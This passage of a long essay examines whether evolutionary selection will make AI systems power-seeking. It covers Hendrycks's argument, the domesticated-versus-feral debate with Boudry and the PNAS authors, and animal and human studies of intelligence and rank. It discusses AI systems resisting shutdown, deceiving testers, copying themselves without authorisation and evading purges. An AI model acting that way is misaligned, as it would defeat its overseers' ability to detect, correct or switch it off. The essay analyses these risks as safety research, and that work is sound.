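Goertzel's remedy is for thousands or millions of people to own, develop and govern AGI in the open. He worries that fear of AI will lead to rules that hand it to a small elite. Shared ownership would make it harder for one person to turn AGI against the rest, but it would also give powerful systems to more people who might misuse them. If 1,000 independent owners each had a one in 1,000 chance per year of attempting something catastrophic, the chance that at least one of them tried within a year would be about 63%. Whether that is worse than trusting a single owner depends on whether the other 999 could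 stop the attempt, which depends on whether AGI helps defenders more than attackers.

Garriga-Alonso expects alignment to come almost by default, but he doesn't conclude that AGI will be good for everyone. His list of problems to work on next includes making sure that nobody becomes "God-Emperor Forever". He leaves out health and poverty because he thinks economic growth from AGI will solve them if power is well distributed. If power isn't well distributed, he expects the sick and the poor to lose out whatever anyone does for them now.

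## Whether selection will give AI systems the drives of evolved animals

Zador and LeCun expected machines to have no wish to dominate because machines did not evolve. That argument fails if AI systems are now evolving in the relevant sense. Natural selection does not require genes or life. In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions, which Boudry and Friederich quote. Individuals in a population must differ in form or behaviour, the different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring must resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce.

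### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection and that the most influential ones will therefore be selfish. Companies and armies will want agents for different jobs, so the agents will vary. Developers make new systems by modifying old ones, or by reusing their designs and training data, so each generation will resemble the one before. And people will copy some systems far more than others. Web browsers have already changed this way. Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft replaced it with a browser that runs on the same technology as its rival, Chrome.

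A system is more likely to be copied if it is useful or merely seems useful. Hendrycks also compares a system that is easy to switch off with one that an office relies on for its daily work. Managers are more likely to switch off the first, so over time the systems that remain will be the ones that are hard to remove, even if no system wants to survive.

Hendrycks also expects competition to weaken moral rules. An agent that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught, so a firm that uses the less scrupulous agent will tend to do better. Suppose 1% of agents have the weaker rule, and it lets them spread 10% faster than the others in each round of copying. After about 48 rounds, they would make up half of all agents. Regulators would have decades to notice if each round took a year, but less than a year if each took a week. Hendrycks stresses this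 point because the effect of selection depends on the number of generations, not on how long they take.

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an agent's information at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. He says that an AI system that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense. But so is a combine harvester that replaces farm workers, so this kind of selfishness is not evidence of a drive to rule. His case that AI agents will seek power and deceive their owners depends on a further claim, that these habits would also help an agent spread.

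Biologists explain much of the help animals give one another by kinship or the exchange of favours. A gene for helping relatives can spread if r × b > c, where b is what the relative gains, c is what the helper loses, and r is how closely they are related. For full siblings r is 1/2, so the gene spreads if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. A person and an AI system share no ancestry, so r is zero and no gain to the person could make up for a loss to the AI system. Two copies of the same AI system are more closely related than full siblings. Hendrycks therefore thinks the mechanisms behind altruism might backfire, since kinship would favour AI systems that help each other against people.

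Exchange protects the weaker party only while that party has something to offer. A vampire bat that has fed well will regurgitate blood for a hungry companion, which may return the favour another night. Selfish people also need others to get what they want, but Hendrycks expects AI systems to stop needing people once they do every job better. He compares this to a jury, which usually judges better than a single expert, but not if half the jurors are toddlers. Kindness can also bring the benefits of a good reputation, but this would protect people only if those dealing with the AI systems cared how the systems treated people.

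This is a sound reason not to rely on gratitude from machines that can do without us. It applies less before then, while people own the computers and decide which programs run on them, because pleasing people is the main way for an AI system to get copied during that time.

### Who does the selecting

Hendrycks supports his case with the Price equation, which describes how a trait spreads in any population, living or not. If copies resemble their originals exactly, it reads

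change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies an individual leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose 10% of AI systems resist being switched off, and users make 1.2 times as many copies of each of these as of each other system. The resisting share rises to 11.8% after one round and to about 81% after 20. If developers instead discard half of the resisting systems in each round, the share falls to 5.3% after one round and to almost zero after 20.

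Boudry and Friederich's main answer is that Lewontin's conditions hold whether or not someone chooses what reproduces, so we can't use them to determine whether AI systems will become selfish. They accuse Hendrycks of starting from the minimal definition of natural selection, which covers a farmer choosing which cow to breed from, and then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses. Hendrycks had defended ignoring the difference by arguing that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether selection is taking place, but say it is decisive for which traits selection will favour.

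They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations on a scale from strongly to weakly Darwinian along several dimensions. In a strongly Darwinian population, offspring inherit only from their parents, changes are small and unplanned, and success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. AI development is different. Companies borrow ideas from rivals and older systems, so a new system can inherit from many sources. Engineers sometimes replace a whole design at once. They also have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, whereas mutations in animals are copying errors. *Evolvable AI* (2026), a paper discussed below, adds that AI systems can pass on what they have learnt, which animals can't do through their genes. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls this inheritance of acquired characteristics "Lamarckian"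 evolution.

Most of these differences are less reassuring than they sound. Bacteria often swap genes across lineages, which helps antibiotic resistance spread faster. Large, planned changes would also speed up the evolution of a dangerous trait if that trait helped systems spread. The important dimension is whether someone with foresight decides which variants to copy, and Boudry and Friederich also treat it as the most important.

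Boudry and Friederich therefore think domestication is a better comparison than evolution in the wild. Breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people, or stopped them from breeding, and many breeds are gentle and obedient as a result. Companies similarly decide which AI systems to develop and release. Boudry and Friederich do not claim that this makes AI safe. People have also bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

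### The farm foxes

The best-known test of selection for tameness began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev started breeding silver foxes in Siberia. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment with him and continued it after his death, described it in *American Scientist* in 1999. The team started with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. An experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it, and the team scored its reaction. They bred only the tamest foxes, usually no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. The foxes lived in cages, had only brief contact with people and received no training, so any increase in tameness had to come mainly from their genes.

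By the sixth generation, some pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do, and the team added a top "elite" class for them. Elite foxes made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70–80% by 1999, after 30 to 35 generations. The institute bred a separate line for aggression towards people, and those foxes became more aggressive.

In 2020 the biologist Kathryn Lord and colleagues criticised the usual account of the experiment in *Trends in Ecology & Evolution*. The founding foxes descended from animals on Canadian fur farms, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century and had some reason to prefer ones that were easy to handle. Because the stock was already partly tame, the experiment doesn't show that anyone can turn a wild species into a friendly one within a few decades. Lord and colleagues mainly disputed the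 claim that selection for tameness alone had produced spotted coats and floppy ears. Their criticism doesn't cast doubt on the rise in elite foxes during the experiment, which is good evidence that steady selection can make animals tamer even while they compete to breed.

The test worked because a fox pup can't fake friendliness toward the experimenter, but an AI system that understood what its developers were looking for might behave well only while they were watching. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system must already be selfish, so selection can't be what made it selfish. They add that deception could arise by natural selection only if each generation became slightly more selfish without its designers noticing and selecting against it, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this.

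That is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but it matters little for safety if selfishness can come from somewhere else, such as rewards for finishing tasks. Selection can also produce disguise without any intention to deceive, when people select by what they can see. Rice farmers who weed by hand pull up the barnyard grass they recognise, and over many generations this has produced a form of the weed whose seedlings look like rice. Developers have more control than these farmers, because barnyard grass sows itself and an AI system normally spreads only if people copy it, but they too will keep any faults they can't see.

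Hendrycks's hard-to-remove office system is a similar case. Its owners choose to keep it, so the selection isn't blind, but they don't mean to favor systems that are hard to remove. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for people changing a breed without meaning to, and placed it between deliberate breeding and natural selection. Much of what happens to commercial software is probably unconscious selection.

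Boudry and Friederich discuss whether commercial pressure could defeat the breeders' intentions. Hendrycks points out that Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect, while the more capable systems that replaced such programs are largely opaque. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition made flying safer, because an airline with a bad record loses passengers. For example, security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped to bankrupt Pan Am. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, since it can go wrong in many more ways. On opacity, they note that farmers bred animals and crops for thousands of years without understanding inheritance. The farmers had accidents too, such as potato varieties that turned poisonous, but those varieties did not spread unless someone planted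 them.

### If AI goes feral

Boudry and Friederich accept much of Hendrycks's argument for AI systems that copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing time and money over many generations. They think such systems would probably come to seek dominance and fight against being switched off, which would be a grave danger to human societies. They call these systems "feral", like farm animals that have escaped and now choose their own mates. They illustrate the danger with "Robotic Park", a thought experiment by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in which millions of robots fight inside a walled jungle for control of a factory, and the winners build more robots like themselves.

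Escaped domesticated animals take time to become wild again. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how animals and plants go feral, notes that domestication can leave an organism less able to thrive in nature, though some populations still do. One reader of Boudry's later essay pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. An escaped AI system would likewise start with whatever character its developers had given it. How long it kept that character would depend on how many generations passed and whether kindness to people slowed its spread.

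Boudry and Friederich also argue that very intelligent machines might plan their own evolution instead of submitting to blind selection. This is plausible but offers people little reassurance, because the machines would select for what they themselves wanted, and humans would have lost control of the selection as completely as if it were blind.

### The exchange in PNAS

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They define evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the standard of success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem"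 scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. Boudry and Friederich draw nearly the same distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

Their examples include Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, agrees that Tierra produced parasites, deception and arms races much like those in nature, although nobody had designed them. This is strong evidence that blind selection can work in software as it does in living things. It is weaker evidence about large AI systems on the open internet, because Tierra's programs are tiny and run in a sealed environment.

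The three researchers expect danger well before AI reaches human intelligence. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it manipulates the mammals it infects, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account of the paper from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The researchers also share Heylighen's worry that systems that copy themselves would take resources people need.

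Their main objection to the comparison with domestication is that farmers bred animals for milk yield and coat colour, which didn't affect how well farmers could control them. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and people can control animals because they have more of it. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any human without becoming harder to control. But a chess program has no information about the people who run it, so it doesn't show whether a system with that information would stay obedient. Sheepdogs are a better example for him, since shepherds bred them to be both clever and obedient, but they are still nowhere near clever enough to outwit a shepherd, so they don't show whether an animal that could would still obey.

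Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also doubt that anyone is in charge of the breeding. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Even if its maker selected for docility, a social media platform might then select for holding people's attention, and criminals for skill at attack. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from thousands of people making separate choices, and because those people wanted different things, they produced many kinds of dog. He says that a system bred for crime would be dangerous in the way cigarettes are, because people designed it to serve bad ends. He is right that this isn't blind selection, but that doesn't reduce the harm to the victims.

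Any attempt to stamp out feral AI would select for the copies best at evading it. Suppose a million copies are running and 100 of them can avoid detection. A purge that removes 99% of the rest leaves about 10,000 ordinary copies, so the evaders' share rises from 0.01% to about 1%. If the survivors multiply equally fast, a second such purge raises that share to about half, and a third raises it to 99%. Boudry accepts this argument, and he thinks AI systems will probably go feral at some point, by accident or malice. But he expects a lasting arms race, like the decades-long one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting the feral ones. This requires the obedient systems to be about as capable as the feral ones and to stay obedient.

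Boudry sent PNAS a shortened version of his argument as a letter, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*. They quote his complaint that their "assessment of how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime" was overstated. They answer that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, governments should act on the worst outcome that experts consider possible. They add that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. For example, if a system fails disastrously in one task in 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that 10,000 tests will find no such failure. They also cite reports that AI systems have already copied themselves, in some cases without authorisation. Müller and colleagues don't attribute this to evolution, but say that it makes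 a move to the ecosystem scenario possible.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that extreme caution also has downsides. His example is the countries that suspended the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine for fear of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. This shows that one should consider the downsides of a precaution, but they may be small for a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, which Boudry supports.

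His argument about deception is less convincing. He says that language models only appear to deceive, because "nothing about its future propagation depends" on whether a model fools anyone. But his earlier essay argued that deception harms a model's prospects because companies retrain models they catch deceiving. If so, fooling the testers improves a model's prospects. That is enough for selection to favour deception that testers miss, though it would not give the model a wish to survive.

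### Facts that would decide it

Everyone in the exchange agrees that blind evolution of AI would be dangerous and that nobody should release self-replicating agents. They disagree about how close AI is to that point and how much damage would follow. Shweta Rana and Harpreet Singh, who work at the Indian Council of Medical Research, suggested a way to make the dispute measurable. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want assessors to ask of any AI system whether it

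- can create new copies or instances of itself,
- passes on memories, tools, code or other changes that persist,
- has a way of producing variants, such as rewriting its own instructions,
- faces pressures that favour some variants over others, and
- has access to browsers, cloud computers, robots or other parts of the outside world.

Rana and Singh also propose that developers record each system's descent, as breeders keep pedigrees, and release a system only if it cannot obtain cloud computing or deploy itself unsupervised. These rules are workable, but most are simple prohibitions, and they do not specify how much variation or copying would be too much.

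The spread of unauthorised copies can be measured like the spread of a disease, by the average number of new copies each one makes before someone removes it. If ten copies escape and each makes 0.6 new ones on average, they will probably be gone after a handful of rounds. If each makes 1.2, there will be nearly 400 in the twentieth round. Reports that a system has copied itself once or twice do not show whether the number is above 1, because copies must keep finding computers and electricity that nobody cuts off. Evidence that the number was below 1 for the most capable systems, and was not rising, would favour Boudry. A number above 1 would make the feral scenario real if the copies also varied and passed on their differences. Identical copies would still be a dangerous computer virus, but they would not evolve.

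A different measurement would test whether breeding works while people still control it. Developers could plant a known fault in some systems and select for good behaviour over many generations. A separate team that knows about the fault would then check how many systems still have it. If the fault disappeared at every level of ability, AI would resemble the foxes. If selection removed it from weak systems but taught strong ones to hide it, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry would be right that breeding for intelligence undermines the breeder.

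## Whether intelligence explains rank and success among humans and other animals

Turing expected machines to take control once they could outthink people, apparently assuming that control follows from intelligence. We can test that assumption on humans and other animals, who differ in both intelligence and rank. If it holds generally, the most intelligent members of a group should tend to rank highest, and more intelligent species should be more successful.

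### Rank in animal groups

In most social species, high-ranking animals are older and better able to fight for their position, according to *Executive functions and brain morphology*, a study of cichlid fish. Family can matter even more. *Peace Lessons from an Unlikely Source* describes macaque and baboon societies where a mother's rank predicts her newborn daughter's future rank almost perfectly. A young monkey learns whom she can beat from which fights bring her mother and sisters running when she screams. When experimenters reduced that family support, dominant females could not keep their positions. A very intelligent daughter of a low-ranking mother would presumably stay near the bottom.

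In some species, animals that learn better also tend to rank higher. In *Group social rank is associated with performance on a spatial learning task*, Langley, van Horik and colleagues (2018) kept 18 male pheasants in a pen with 16 females and ranked the males using 367 chases, threats, pecks and retreats. Fifteen of the males then had 14 attempts each to learn which of two tunnels led out of a test chamber. Higher-ranking males chose correctly more often.

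Learning well might help an animal gain rank, or high rank might improve its learning, for instance by bringing a bird more food and fewer attacks. The same team tried to separate these explanations in *The relationship between social rank and spatial learning in pheasants, Phasianus colchicus* (2018). They tested how well 149 chicks learned which of two covered wells held a mealworm, released them into the wild, and caught adult males the following spring. A male's score as a chick did not predict his adult rank, but his most recent rank predicted how well he learned as an adult, even when he was tested in a pen with no rival males. Only 11 of the 22 males they caught had grown up in the experiment, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of early ability. It is still a good reason not to assume that cleverness causes high rank in animals.

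Results from other species are mixed. *Characterizing innovators* found that dominant black-capped chickadees were better than subordinates at pulling a lever for food, but birds that solved this task were no more likely to solve another that involved tearing paper. By contrast, in experiments on long-tailed macaques reviewed by Langley and colleagues, subordinates made fewer errors, and an animal that fell in rank began to make fewer too. *Done deal*, a study of dogs that live together, found that rank had no effect when the dogs had to find their own way round an obstacle, but high-ranking dogs improved faster after watching their owner do it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Social Dominance Status* (Varholick, Bailoo and colleagues, 2021) gathered 55 experiments on male laboratory mice and found little evidence of systematic differences in behaviour between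 top-ranked and bottom-ranked cage-mates. The experiments' methods varied so much that real differences could have gone undetected.

Rank also affects whether an animal shows what it can do. Subordinate rhesus macaques, the species studied in *Low-status monkeys “play dumb” when learning in mixed social groups* (Drea and Wallen, 1999), have failed to use a solution they had already learnt while dominant animals were present. Anyone who watched only the mixed group would have underestimated them. Some subordinates use their intelligence to get around their low rank. *Exploring individual variation in associative learning abilities through an operant conditioning task* mentions low-ranking baboons that run ahead to reach food before a dominant one arrives.

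A comparison of two macaque species is better evidence than Zador and LeCun's own examples for their claim that a drive to dominate is separate from intelligence, because the researchers gave both species the same tasks. Rhesus macaques have harsh hierarchies, and Barbary macaques are much more tolerant. According to *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind*, the two did about equally well at following another's gaze and recognising what another individual knew or was trying to do. The comparison doesn't tell us much about control. *The centennial of the pecking order*, a review of a century of research on dominance, reports the criticism that strength and fighting give an incomplete picture of social power even among animals.

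### Leadership among people

Intelligence helps people become leaders, but only a little. *Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) combined 151 samples from 96 sources and estimated a correlation of 0.21 between the two, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Correcting for samples that cover only part of the range of human ability raised the estimate to 0.27. At that correlation, if both traits follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people would be the better leader about 59% of the time. The relation was stronger in studies that measured intelligence by other people's impressions than in those that used written tests, perhaps because people assume their leaders are clever.

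A single correlation can hide a curve. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, tested whether a leader can be too intelligent for the group. Simonton had worked out the theory in 1985. He assumed that people struggle to follow a leader who is more than about one standard deviation above them, which is 15 or 16 IQ points, and that people cleverer than the leader may challenge him. The leader's influence is then the share of the group who are below him but can still follow him, minus the share who can outthink him. For a leader z standard deviations above the group's average, this is

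influence = [Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)]

where Φ(z) is the share of the group who score below z on a bell curve. An average leader gets 34% minus 50%, or −16%. The result is highest at z = 0.5 + ln 2, or about 1.2, where it reaches 19%. It falls to 11% at two standard deviations and 2% at three.

Antonakis and colleagues collected ratings of 379 middle managers, mostly from seven multinational companies, and had intelligence scores for 171 of them. They had expected the best-rated leaders to have an IQ of about 124, because they assumed that the staff in the study averaged about 106. Ratings for good leadership rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell. The effects were small and the sample was modest. After accounting for personality, age and sex, a straight-line effect of intelligence explained only half a percentage point of the variation in ratings, and adding the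 curve explained about three points more.

The ratings also measure what colleagues thought of the managers, which can differ from how well the managers did their jobs. Antonakis and colleagues quote a psychologist's 1969 remark that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". They also mention Simonton's finding that the brightest American presidents seem to have performed best in office but won election by the narrowest margins.

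Taken literally, the theory implies that a superintelligence would have no influence, because nobody would be close enough to it in intelligence to understand it. But Simonton assumed that clever leaders don't simplify what they say, since that would seem condescending to slower listeners and crude to quicker ones. A machine could avoid this problem by talking to each person separately, at whatever level suits them, whereas a politician has to give everyone the same speech. It might also get its way without leading anyone, as Good's machine did by choosing its own operators.

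We can't infer much about machines from the weak correlation between intelligence and success among humans, because it describes differences within one species. Height may not predict which professional basketball player scores most, but any of those players would beat a team of six-year-olds. A machine far outside the human range might have advantages that don't show up when people with IQs of 100 and 120 compete for the same job.

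### Why humans and chimpanzees differ so much

Humans differ from other apes enough to matter, but not simply in reasoning power. In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Some tests were about the physical world, such as remembering where a reward was or using a tool to reach it. The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% of these right, and the orangutans about 59%. Other tests were social, such as copying a solution or understanding a pointing finger. The children got about 74% right, roughly twice as many as either group of apes.

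The demonstrators were human, so the children were learning from their own species and the apes were not. That may have exaggerated the gap on the social tests. It also makes the result on the physical tests more striking, because the children's advantage was in learning from others, and they were no better than chimpanzees at handling objects and quantities, even though humans grow up to build things like bridges.

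In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich builds on this advantage to argue that people owe their power to cumulative culture, the knowledge and skill that people pass on and improve over generations, beyond what one individual could invent. For example, Robert Burke and William Wills, who led an expedition across Australia in 1860 and 1861, ran short of food in country where the Yandruwandha people lived well. They ate cakes made from nardoo, a local fern, but skipped steps in the traditional preparation that make it safe. They starved even though they had plenty of nardoo to eat, probably because the fern destroyed their vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha took in a third man, John King, and he survived. Burke and Wills had normal human brains but lacked knowledge that no one could have worked out in a few weeks.

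Henrich uses two imaginary populations to show how much learning from others can matter. Each Genius has a 1 in 10 chance of inventing something useful alone, and each Butterfly a 1 in 1,000 chance. A Genius has one friend to learn from, while a Butterfly has ten. Anyone whose friend has the invention picks it up half the time. If p is the chance of inventing it alone and n is the number of friends, the share of the population that ends up with it, q, satisfies

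q = p + (1 − p) × [1 − (1 − q/2)^n]

By this calculation, about 18% of the Geniuses and about 99.9% of the Butterflies have the invention, even though the Butterflies are a hundred times worse at inventing.

If Henrich is right, humans settle the fate of other apes because they live in large populations that keep what their members learn. This changes the second premise of the argument from gorillas, which is that humans have this power because they are more intelligent. But learning from others is itself a mental ability. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, argue that human brains also have a distinct architecture, which can change how it processes information to suit a task. Chimpanzees brought up in human homes have never learnt algebra, so culture explains human power only together with brains that can absorb it.

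AI systems could come close to the limiting case of Henrich's model, in which each copy has every other copy as a friend and always succeeds in learning from it. If one copy learns something and its developers add it to the weights, every copy can have it at once. A machine no cleverer than a person might therefore gain a great deal of power by being one of many such machines. This depends on developers, or the copies themselves, passing on what each copy learns to the rest.

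Henrich's inventors also make independent attempts, whereas identical copies of an AI may not. Suppose any one inventor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having an idea. If 3,000 inventors think independently, the chance that at least one has it is about 95%. If 3,000 copies think identically, the chance is still 1 in 1,000. Real copies would meet different problems and make some random choices, so their chance would fall somewhere between these two figures.

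Another limit is that people can learn from machines, whereas gorillas can't read what people write. A proof or a drug recipe that a machine writes in plain language adds to human knowledge too. But people would fall behind if machines shared what they knew in forms people couldn't read, such as changes to a network's weights, or produced more than anyone had time to study.

### Large brains and extinction

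Success for a species might also mean not dying out. In a 2005 study of more than 600 attempts to introduce birds to new places, the biologist Daniel Sol and colleagues found that species with large brains for their size were more likely to establish themselves. In 2007 they found that such birds also have lower death rates in the wild. The usual explanation is that a flexible animal can find new foods and avoid new dangers.

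In a 2016 comparison of 474 mammal species, Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found that species with larger brains tend to face a higher risk of extinction today. They traced this to slow breeding. Large-brained mammals have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters, so their numbers recover slowly. Once the researchers accounted for these traits, they found that brain size had no direct effect on extinction risk outside the primates.

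A 2022 study by Jacob Dembitzer and colleagues seems to show the opposite. They compared mammals that died out around the last Ice Age with related species that survived. The survivors' brains were about 50% larger than those of extinct species of similar body size. Human hunting probably contributed to many of these extinctions.

These findings can all be true, because animals can live longer without their population growing faster, and because cleverness helps more against some threats than others. Suppose half the adults of a small-brained species survive each year and every 100 adults add 60 new ones, so the population grows by 10% a year. In a large-brained species, 85% survive but every 100 adults add only 20, so it grows by 5%. Its members live longer, as Sol's birds do. If clearing the forest then kills an extra 10% of each population every year, the small-brained species shrinks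 by 1% a year and halves in about 69 years, while the large-brained one shrinks by 5.5% a year and halves in about 12.

If the threat is instead hunters whom a clever animal can learn to avoid, the result may reverse. If hunters kill 12% of the small-brained animals each year and 3% of the large-brained ones, the small-brained species shrinks by about 3% a year while the large-brained one grows by about 2%. The extinct mammals Dembitzer studied were mostly big, slow-breeding animals, and among slow breeders the cleverer ones may well have coped better with people. A large brain is less useful against the bulldozers and guns their descendants now face.

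The drawback that Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues identified hardly applies to software. An AI system needs chips and electricity, which may be scarce, but being intelligent doesn't force it to reproduce slowly.

### Klotz on intelligence as a danger to its owner

Even if software avoids these drawbacks, general intelligence may be a bad strategy for survival, Klotz thinks in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026). He judges a strategy by how long the lineage using it lasts. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, while horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million, or about 1,500 times as long, without anything like general intelligence. Sharks and crocodilians have also survived mass extinctions, and bacteria far outweigh all animals combined.

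Klotz uses mass extinctions to test whether intelligence helps species survive. About three-quarters of species died out after an asteroid struck 66 million years ago. The survivors tended to be small, eat many kinds of food, and live in burrows or water. Mammals evolved larger brains only afterwards, as they moved into the places the dinosaurs had left. Klotz concludes that intelligence helps a species exploit new opportunities but has no record of helping it survive a catastrophe.

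Klotz's main argument is about dangers that a species creates for itself. People took roughly 290,000 years to develop farming and another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. The knowledge used to cure diseases can also be used to design them, and he thinks general intelligence is, by its nature, similarly capable of both good and harm. Good aims would not remove the problem, because an agent can change the world in ways it can't fully predict. He concludes that even a well-aligned AGI could cause a catastrophe, and that those who want to build AGI should have to show that the risks are manageable.

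The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair because it sets one species against a whole group. No single species of horseshoe crab has lasted 450 million years, and mammal species typically last only one million to a few million years. A fairer comparison would be with primates, which have existed for more than 50 million years, or mammals, which go back about 200 million. Klotz also admits a bias in that we see only the simple lineages that survived and not the many that died out.

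The evidence from mass extinctions is also weaker than it looks. Klotz points out that studies of the asteroid's survivors don't list brain size among the traits that mattered, but such studies can only list traits that someone has tested. No animal alive at the time had general intelligence, so we can't tell from the extinction whether it helps. Humans can now change an asteroid's orbit, which no other animal can do. In 2022, a NASA spacecraft deliberately hit a small asteroid called Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. Dimorphos posed no danger, and moving a much bigger object would be far harder.

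Klotz goes too far in saying that general intelligence is apparently the only biological strategy that threatens the species that has it. Natural selection can drive a population to extinction, which biologists call "evolutionary suicide". When cells of the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* starve, they gather, and some die while others form tough spores. Mutant cheats form more than their share of the spores in a mixed group but hardly any by themselves. In 2003 Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer reported that some of these cheats spread through laboratory populations until the populations collapsed and died out. Other bacteria can make their surroundings so acidic as they grow that the whole population dies.

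Cyanobacteria, which Klotz lists among the great survivors, changed the planet more than any other microbe by adding oxygen to the air. The oxygen probably poisoned many other microbes, and some geologists think it also set off an ice age that covered nearly the whole Earth. Cyanobacteria survived without being able to foresee that they would.

A weaker version of Klotz's argument survives these objections. The bacterial disasters were local, so other populations of the same species survived. Humans, however, can endanger their whole species at once, and have been able to only since about the middle of the twentieth century. That is too short a time for us to judge how large the danger is. If the chance of self-destruction had been 1% every year since 1945, humanity would still have had about a 44% chance of surviving until now.

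It is less clear that an aligned AGI would pose the same danger. The threat nuclear weapons pose to humanity comes as much from conflict between the rival governments that own them as from the physics. An AGI that served people well might help them avoid such conflicts or notice dangerous side effects earlier, but it might also give every government and terrorist group new weapons. Klotz is right that alignment alone doesn't determine which effect would be larger, but he has not shown that general intelligence must do more harm than good.

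If people wiped themselves out 500 years from now, after clearing the last of the gorillas' forest, they would have failed by Klotz's measure but would still have decided what happened to gorillas. A machine that was bad at long-term survival could likewise decide what happens to us.

### When the less intelligent party gets its way

Some people hope that humans could direct machines more intelligent than themselves, since less intelligent parties sometimes direct more intelligent ones. LeCun's managers with clever staff are the most familiar example. The leadership studies give him some support, because if intelligence predicts leadership so weakly, many people must work under someone less intelligent than they are. But managers, like the minister with the clever adviser, can rely on salaries and the police. Rulers have lost control when their subordinates held the military power. The sultans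 of Egypt relied on slave soldiers called Mamluks because they fought so well. In 1250 a group of them killed the sultan, and Mamluks ruled the country until 1517.

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton said that the only case we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one is a mother controlled by her baby. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, so the baby gets what it needs without being able to force or outwit anyone. Hinton wanted AI to have maternal instincts for this reason. He said he did not know how to build them into a machine but thought researchers should be working on it.

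The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with the framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's chief executive, preferred to aim for a cooperative relationship between people and AI.

Li identifies the main weakness in this comparison. A baby controls when its mother gets up at night, but she decides where it lives, what it eats and whom it meets. The relationship protects the baby's survival and usually its welfare, but gives it almost no control over its future. Anyone who thinks a good outcome requires humans to control their own future should not be satisfied with that. Good parents also raise children to become independent, whereas people might remain dependent on a superintelligence for ever.

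Maternal care also has limits that come from its evolution. The biologist Robert Trivers pointed out in 1974 that a mother and her infant have different interests, because she is equally related to all her children while each child is more closely related to itself than to its siblings. Selection favours a mother who stops feeding an infant when continuing would harm her other children more than it would help that infant. But it also favours an infant who tries to keep feeding until the harm to its full siblings is twice its own gain. Mothers in desperate poverty have abandoned babies, and European foundling hospitals took in enormous numbers of them. A mother's protectiveness can also endanger others, as when a bear that would die for her cubs kills a hiker who comes near them. An AI as devoted to its owner as a mother is to her young could be a serious danger to everyone else.

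The proposal still has some value. Developers would not have to copy the limits of real mothers, and could try to build in care for everyone and respect for people's choices. Hinton's example shows that a strong and intelligent agent can reliably serve a helpless one without being forced to. Natural selection produced that reliability in mothers, so developers would need another way to produce it and a way to check that they had succeeded.

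Parasites steer more intelligent animals without relying on their affection. A fungus of the genus *Ophiocordyceps* makes an infected ant climb a plant and clamp its jaws on it, then kills the ant and grows out of its head to spread spores. A cuckoo chick in a reed warbler's nest begs with calls that sound like a whole brood, so the warblers bring it enough food for several chicks. Both parasites exploit a fixed response that the host can't easily change, so neither has to outthink its host.

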